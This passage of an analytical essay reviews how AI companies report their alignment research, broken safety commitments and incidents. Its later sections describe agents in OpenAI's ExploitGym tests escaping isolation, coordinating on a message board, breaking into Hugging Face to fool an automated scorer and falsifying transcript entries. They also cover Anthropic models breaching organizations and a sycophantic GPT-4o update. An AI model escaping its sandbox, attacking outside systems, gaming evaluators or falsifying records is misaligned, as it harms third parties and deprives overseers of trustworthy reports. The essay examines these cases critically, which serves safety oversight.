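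Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 after giving it to American testers but not to AISI. ITPro reported that this was the first time AISI had missed out on testing an Anthropic model before release, which conflicts with Politico's account of Claude 3. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release only a week earlier.

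Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article.

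Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee about Mythos 5.1. He said that AISI talked to developers every day and had long-standing arrangements to test their models, and that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. His answer makes it less likely that Anthropic had a particular quarrel with AISI, but it is more worrying for AISI than a quarrel would be. In 2024, when companies were reportedly the ones withholding access, a British law might have solved the problem. If the American government now decides when companies may share a model, a British law requiring early access could leave them unable to obey both governments.

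## AI companies on the results of their alignment research

Frontier developers do their own alignment research, using unreleased models and far more computing power than a non-profit like Redwood can afford. They also sell the systems whose safety they are studying. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published plans for this research, but only OpenAI set a deadline and a budget, and it disbanded the team responsible for the plan within a year.

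### OpenAI's plan to have AI do the research

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's alignment strategy in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). The company would train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, train other models to help people make those judgements, and eventually train models to do alignment research. The last step mattered most because they knew of no method that would keep working however capable AI became. They hoped to build a system just good enough to find better methods than people could.

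OpenAI had some evidence for the first two steps. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, to those of a model 100 times its size without that training. When a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws than people who did not. But InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions and was not always truthful. Some customers also found it less creative, which OpenAI had not noticed from public tests.

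The three researchers promised to be transparent about how well their techniques worked, and they listed weaknesses in the plan. The most serious was that the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use if it was not properly aligned, in which case AI would not help much with the problem. They also acknowledged that OpenAI was underinvesting in interpretability and in making models robust, and they invited specialists in both subjects to apply for jobs.

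### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead a new team to carry out the strategy. The team's goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027.

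The team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To check that they could trust it, they would search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of trouble inside the model. They would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether their methods detected the misalignment.

OpenAI set itself a goal that was easier to check than those of most organizations in this field. It said that success would require convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved, so it could not simply declare its own success, as organizations that judge themselves usually can.

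The promise of resources was less precise. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. It did not say whether the team would get most of this early on or in the final year. It also expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have argued that the computing power they used counted towards the 20%. Because the promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more.

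### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023. People will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, but nobody can run that experiment yet. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, substituted a small model for the human supervisor:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
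2. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(large model with flawed labels − small model) ÷ (large model with correct labels − small model)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of answers right, and the large one gets 80% after perfect supervision. If the large model gets 70% after learning from the small one, it has recovered half the gap. A score of zero means the large model only matched the small one.

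The large models almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce the large model's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. This raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, the share had started at about 25%.

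The 80% figure applies only to the language tasks. On chess puzzles, large models recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, though going through models of intermediate size helped. On the third task, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, large models usually recovered only about 10%. This task was the closest to OpenAI's alignment work, because developers rely on such predictions when they train a model on human feedback.

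Burns and colleagues wrote that none of their methods worked consistently, that they did not recommend using them in practice, and that the standard way of training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They also gave two reasons why their experiment might be easier than the real problem. The large models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, while nobody has written down superhuman knowledge for a future model to learn from. A future model may also be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

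Later theoretical work supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on the strong model's errors and traces the main errors to the weak supervisor and the training objective. If the supervisor must already be fairly good, the method will help least when people least understand what the AI is doing, which is the case OpenAI set out to solve.

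### How the team ended

Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to 20%. Half a dozen anonymous sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra processors. One said the team was never told how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1 or 2% a year until a huge final instalment.

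Most of the sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and staff forced Altman's return. One said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If the shortage began only after November, the plan may have failed because of the fight over who ran the company, but if it began earlier, OpenAI was already neglecting its promise when relations were good.

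Fortune's anonymous sources had reason to be angry, but they described specific refusals and named the executive who delivered them, and Leike had complained publicly about the same shortage of computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. The most charitable defence is that the four years had not passed, so OpenAI could still have delivered most of the computing power later, though disbanding the team made that much harder to believe.

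Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus on the models it was developing and do less theoretical work on future ones. That approach has the advantage that researchers can test their ideas on a model that exists, but it differed from the plan OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

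Altman and Brockman's reply, as Kahn reports it, did not say how much computing power the Superalignment team received, how far it got towards an automated researcher, or whether OpenAI still intended to meet the 2027 deadline. A proper review of Superalignment would cover all three. In a 2025 statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI conceded that it had once pictured the arrival of human-level AI as a single leap, and said it now expected a series of steps from which it could learn by releasing each system. This change of view helps explain why OpenAI lost interest in a crash programme, but it does not show what the programme achieved.

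### DeepMind's bet on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's safety team reviews its own work in blog posts for other researchers. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes three "big bets": helping people supervise AI that knows more than they do, testing models for dangerous abilities, and interpretability. In a reply under the post, a team member said the team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted.

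Shah and colleagues reported several disappointments. Other researchers had used Tracr, a tool for building models whose inner workings are known in advance, less than Shah and colleagues had hoped. An attempt to trace how a model recalls facts fell short of its goal. They had also studied why some networks suddenly improve late in training, hoping the answer would help with safety, but that hope had "mostly not panned out".

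Their results on debate were more worrying because they concerned one of the big bets. In a debate, two AI models argue so that a weaker judge can work out which is right. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. Shah and colleagues thought the arguments were good but the judge models were bad at judging them, and planned to train better judges.

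They were much more enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders, the focus of their recent interpretability work. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, few of which mean much on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to represent this list using a few features from a large set, and then to rebuild the list from those features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognize, such as violence or a question mark. DeepMind had designed two improved versions and publicly released a large collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope.

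Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers cannot check an autoencoder's features against one. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with hard problems like detecting a deceptive model, autoencoders should already be useful for easier ones.

The task was to tell from a model's internal activity whether a user wanted to do harm. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Others looked dangerous but were harmless, for instance because the user only wanted the text repeated in capital letters.

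The competing method was a linear probe, a very simple detector that multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. The autoencoder version did the same with one feature or a small set of them. Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoder version to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

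They found instead that the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts. It scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features fitted those examples well but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

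The researchers found a possible reason when they also applied a linear probe to the autoencoder's rebuilt version of the model's activity. This probe scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activity, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. One of their features showed that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could have relied on question marks instead of harmful content. Smith and colleagues corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, and they acknowledged that this made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders.

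The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. It speculated that the whole field had invested too much in them, though it had itself spent much of the previous two years on the method and had encouraged others to use it. It still thought autoencoders would remain useful for exploring data and investigating strange behaviour.

Smith and colleagues said their own experiment would not have been enough to change course, and they also relied on other studies, including one that tried the same comparison on many more datasets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. They wrote in a blog post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, that they had "really wanted SAEs to win", but the advantages kept disappearing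 once they looked hard for a good alternative. Two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind report, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might perform worse than a linear probe at this task, because a detector restricted to a few concepts won't necessarily work better on unfamiliar prompts. He thought that doing worse than such a simple method should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not just of autoencoders.

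He preferred tasks for which researchers lack the labelled examples that a probe needs. In one of his experiments, a model had learned to guess people's occupations from their biographies partly by relying on gender. He used an autoencoder to find and remove the gender-related features without any examples labelled by gender. But he conceded that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, which made him less confident that his method would succeed on a harder problem.

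Another reader pointed out that DeepMind had started with a human concept, "harmful intent", and looked for it inside the model. The model's concepts may differ from human ones, and autoencoders are appealing because they might reveal how. The reader suggested predicting the model's future behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request.

Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that several other practical attempts had also failed and that most of the successes seemed contrived. He thought that if the method were as good as people had hoped, it should not be this hard to find uses for it. He admitted that his team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent test deserved. I think this is the right reading, because the single experiment proves little but the shortage of convincing successes after so much work is hard to dismiss.

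DeepMind stuck to its decision. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, confirm that the team moved most of its interpretability effort to other topics. The team also helped put probes into the safeguards that protect Gemini, Google's main AI model, against misuse. This is a better outcome than most self-evaluations in this field report, because researchers mostly gave up a favourite method and probes, the simpler method that beat it, ended up in a product. They have not dropped autoencoders completely, since they released a second Gemma Scope for outside researchers.

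Shah and Farquhar also changed their minds about working on the alignment of current Gemini models. Their team used to avoid this work because those models seemed a poor guide to future dangers. The team now thinks that today's models may be similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for the lessons of this work to carry over.

Shah and Farquhar's claims of influence are weaker. They have the "impression" that their work persuaded the field to value a model's written reasoning as a way to monitor the model, and they believe their shift away from autoencoders significantly influenced other researchers. Both claims are plausible, but Shah and Farquhar wrote the main position paper on written reasoning with many other organizations, and they do not try to estimate what would have happened without DeepMind.

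### Anthropic's three scenarios and the tests of 2025

In its "Core Views" statement of March 2023, Anthropic considered that making advanced AI safe might turn out to be fairly easy, difficult but achievable, or practically impossible. It planned a mixture of research to suit all three possibilities, which makes its promise hard to break. If the problem proved practically impossible, Anthropic would collect the evidence and raise the alarm.

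Anthropic's approach is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but it gives outsiders little to check. Anthropic set no date and did not say what evidence would convince it that the alignment problem was impossible to solve. A company that earns its money from AI has an incentive to keep finding the evidence inconclusive. OpenAI disbanded its team, but readers can still check in mid-2027 whether the company has met its goal.

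In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten target failures. OpenAI had hoped in 2022 to hand this sort of work over to AI. The ten failures had been identified beforehand, so the result is encouraging for problems that people can already specify, but alignment researchers worry most about failures that a capable model might hide.

The companies came closer to an external evaluation in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own Claude models did. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused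 less often but made more mistakes.

Neither company could quietly drop an embarrassing result, because its competitor was publishing it. Each had a commercial reason to look for faults in the other's models, but also a reason to be polite, since the other was testing its models at the same time. But the exercise measured how finished models behaved, so it could not show whether either company's research would work on much more capable systems. It therefore did not replace a review of plans like Superalignment.

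### Why the bad news comes from teams

The clearest negative results in these cases came from small groups of named researchers. Burns and colleagues reported the poor result on ChatGPT's training data, and Smith and colleagues reported the failure of a method they had championed. Companies also admit uncertainty in their own name, as OpenAI did in 2022, but OpenAI was warning about what might go wrong rather than reporting a result. When OpenAI's largest alignment project ended early, readers learned the details from a departing leader and anonymous staff.

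One likely reason is that a team has less to lose from failure than a company does. Smith and colleagues could recommend a better method in the same post that reported their negative results, and LessWrong's moderators featured the post partly because of those results. A company that admits it has no working plan for controlling its future products will have to explain why it is still building them. Former OpenAI employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that their exit agreements let the company take back their shares if they criticized it, though Altman said OpenAI had never done so and would change the terms.

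These are only a few cases, and because teams publish far more than their companies do, they would report more bad news even if both were equally frank. Teams also leave much unreported. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that researchers had published few negative results about this very popular method. DeepMind's team said in 2024 that it would train better judges for its debates and check whether they closed the gap. Two years later Shah and Farquhar wrote that the oversight group was spending most of its effort on debate but had not yet published its recent experiments.

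## AI companies on their broken commitments and safety incidents

OpenAI never explained how to calculate the computing power it had promised to Superalignment, so outsiders could not easily prove that it had broken the promise. A safety framework is more precise because the developer names dangerous abilities that its future models might have and commits to specific safeguards for any model that has them. Outsiders can later compare the company's actions with its commitments, which is fairer than judging it by a standard it never accepted.

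Anthropic published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such a policy binds a company only loosely, because the company can rewrite it and usually runs the tests that show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Small lapses in the first year

The Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. For example, a model that could help people with modest resources and expertise make a chemical or biological weapon would need Level 3 safeguards, which were stricter than those of Level 2. Anthropic deliberately left Level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about such models.

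Anthropic published the first review, *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, in May 2024. The company had found it "extremely valuable" to have a clear policy on catastrophic risks, and had begun letting employees anonymously report concerns about how it was carrying out the policy. In the discussion under *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader asked whether employees could also report concerns to the government. Another suggested showing such internal policies to an outside auditor, who would publish a verdict on them.

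Five months later, Anthropic admitted in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had not always followed the policy to the letter. It had finished one set of tests three days late. In some other tests, it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved its models' performance. Anthropic thought these lapses had posed minimal risk.

The second lapse matters more, because a test that understates a model's abilities may lead a company to conclude that it doesn't need stronger safeguards. But both admissions are specific, and Anthropic could make them only because it had written down in advance what it would do. In the same announcement, it reaffirmed "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

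### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic gave up that commitment 16 months later, in version 3.0 of the policy. To explain the new version, Anthropic (2026) reviewed what it had hoped the old one would achieve.

Anthropic counted it as a success that its Responsible Scaling Policy had pushed its own staff to develop better safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous material about weapons, and that the company had put its Level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. It also reported that other companies had followed its example, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require something of the kind.

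The first claim is convincing because the policy required the safeguards and Anthropic then built them. The second is harder to assess, since other companies might have adopted frameworks anyway. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, claims it originated such policies.

Anthropic also reported three problems:

- The thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but this uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
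- Governments had moved slowly, and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.
- The highest levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organization, that considered it "currently not possible" to protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

This is a more detailed account of failure than most companies give. But Anthropic blames almost everything on immature science, slow governments and the difficulty of the task. It does not consider whether its own releases added to the competition that made pausing such a disadvantage. The admissions also made the old policy look worse, which helped Anthropic justify loosening it.

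Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress on them publicly. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and what it is doing about the danger.

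In the announcement, Anthropic writes of "more realistic unilateral commitments" but never plainly says that it has dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) was clearer, reporting that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic after leaving Open Philanthropy, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. He is right about the policy's text, but Anthropic had encouraged that impression, for example in its October 2024 announcement. A promise to pause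 also matters most when competitors are not pausing, which is when the exception applied.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a former FHI programme, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. They welcomed the new reports, though these still relied largely on Anthropic's own word. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

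Version 3.0 requires independent experts, in some circumstances, to review a Risk Report with little or nothing redacted and publish their assessment. But Anthropic said that this was not yet required for its current models and that it was still running pilots. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a commitment must find the version that applied at the time, which Anthropic makes easier by listing the date of each version.

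### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's account of a bad ChatGPT update in 2025 is narrower than Anthropic's reviews but in some ways more useful, because it explains a single decision. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

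The programmer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". He was delighted by the longer one that followed on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good post-mortem of a computer outage (Willison, 2025).

When training this version, OpenAI began scoring the model's answers partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings probably rewarded flattery, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main scoring method, which had kept flattery in check.

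Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no test for it. Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said this one "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and users' reactions than to the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

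Millions of people could see that the update had failed, so OpenAI lost little by admitting it. OpenAI also disclosed that its own testers had doubts, which outsiders would probably not have learned otherwise. It did not say how many testers objected or who overruled them, and it did not estimate the harm to users.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It also said it would treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the metrics looked good. Outsiders can't check any of this unless OpenAI tells them about a launch it blocked. They can more easily check its promise to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

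### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking problems. The models ran as agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. Some of the agents got out, and hundreds of them worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI mainly blamed a research model that it never intended to release, though its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

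OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and summarized it in a blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The report includes a long chronology, which shows that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents.
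- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a run of ExploitGym whose agents were using such a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an internal system had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed its hacking tests two days later.
- Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.
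- On 19 July, another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate. It found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and announced it the next day.

This chronology is damaging, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. Axios could base its 2026 headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, on the company's own report.

OpenAI's explanation is less satisfactory. It writes that the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But its own responders had identified a message board on 27 June, so the information evidently did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. It also left the June decision out of the blog post, which far more people will read than the technical report. However, OpenAI is franker about blame in the blog post, where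 it writes that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, rather than "could have", as in the report.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible problems, very persistent models, and agents that led one another astray. These events were less unexpected than OpenAI suggests. ExploitGym's creators had already warned that some of the problems might be impossible, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. OpenAI's later review also found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had risen sharply while the company was training one of the models responsible.

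OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its agents much more widely. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so they would be expected to do well on it. An alert also doesn't help if staff let the run continue, as they did in June. A new rule addresses that problem more directly. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

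### What the outside investigators could examine

METR and Redwood Research published a joint report on the same day as OpenAI. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. Cotra had previously run Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' working conditions in unusual detail.

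OpenAI planned for the outside reviewers to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use about $400,000 worth of its AI services for free. They could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

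The terms favored OpenAI. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. To protect themselves, they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

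The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators also did not examine what had happened during training since May. So they could not assess why staff let the run continue in June, or whether the new safeguards would work. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking it was not part of their task.

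They had another problem, which OpenAI had not imposed. No human could read so many transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents too readily, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and thought lawmakers might have to compel companies to grant them. METR agrees that more is necessary and, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR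 urges independent root cause investigations*, wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedies would work. That could take weeks or months, so METR also sees value in quick, narrow investigations that establish the basic facts.

### Where the two reports disagree

The reports agree on the main events, which models took part, and the importance of the impossible problems. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible problem.

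The table shows the most important differences.

| Question | OpenAI's technical report | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find or steal solutions | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
| Did they falsify records of their actions? | They tried, but no observed attempt affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries |
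| What did OpenAI miss beforehand? | Several warnings since May | Outside the agreed scope |
| Will the new safeguards work? | Promising results in its own tests | Outside the agreed scope |

On the first question, the outsiders have the better evidence. They found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce the answer to any problem. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's blog post largely supports this account. It adds that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score", because the scorer never made that check. OpenAI's technical report nevertheless presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers.

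Stealing answers is a familiar kind of cheating, but a large group of agents working for days to deceive their evaluator is closer to what alignment researchers fear. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. During the busiest period, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. A few agents refused to take part, as OpenAI also reports.

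The disagreement about falsified records is harder to resolve. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but OpenAI does not say that they do. The investigators found falsified entries that were small, obvious tests, but warned that they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI should explain the discrepancy, because its new safeguards depend on accurate records of what its agents do.

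Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that OpenAI had told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face had released four weeks earlier.

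A blogger complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that the technical report quoted essentially no reasoning by either the models or OpenAI's employees. The complaint about the models is a little unfair, because OpenAI's blog post quoted many of the agents' thoughts, including what one was thinking when it broke into another company's servers. The complaint about employees is justified, because readers can't learn what a member of staff was thinking when they let the June run continue.

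### Anthropic's incidents and the promises since August

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. In one case, malicious software written by a model ran on 15 systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted hacking tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

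In its August blog post, OpenAI said that its largest planned training run would stay on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. It restarted the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It may have finished its checks by then, but the blog post gave readers no reason to expect such a quick decision.

On 20 September, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions again and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and testing of its most capable models with access to tools. The isolation OpenAI had promised in August was not yet reliable, but the company responded far more cautiously than it had in June.

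On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. As of early October, it was too soon to tell whether the companies would keep these pledges. Embedded evaluators would not have to negotiate access after an accident, as METR and Redwood did. They would add much more if they could also question staff about decisions like the one on 27 June and publish the answers without the company's permission.

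## The turn to policy and public campaigning after 2023

When the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that the industry should pace its progress, MIRI had been campaigning for a worldwide halt for about three years. MIRI admitted in 2020 that its main research project had failed, and since 2023 it has put most of its effort into persuading politicians and the public. ControlAI, a London non-profit with links to Conjecture, seeks a ban on superintelligence by briefing lawmakers one at a time. Both groups have published reviews of their own campaigns, which contain plenty of evidence that people listened but much less that anyone acted differently as a result.

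### Why MIRI changed course

Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief executive, explained the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. But the reaction to ChatGPT had given MIRI some hope, because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had opened a 2023 forum by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI's evidence that campaigning could work also included a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, had organized the statement, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

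MIRI put policy first, communications second and research last. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls they would need to stop AI development later.

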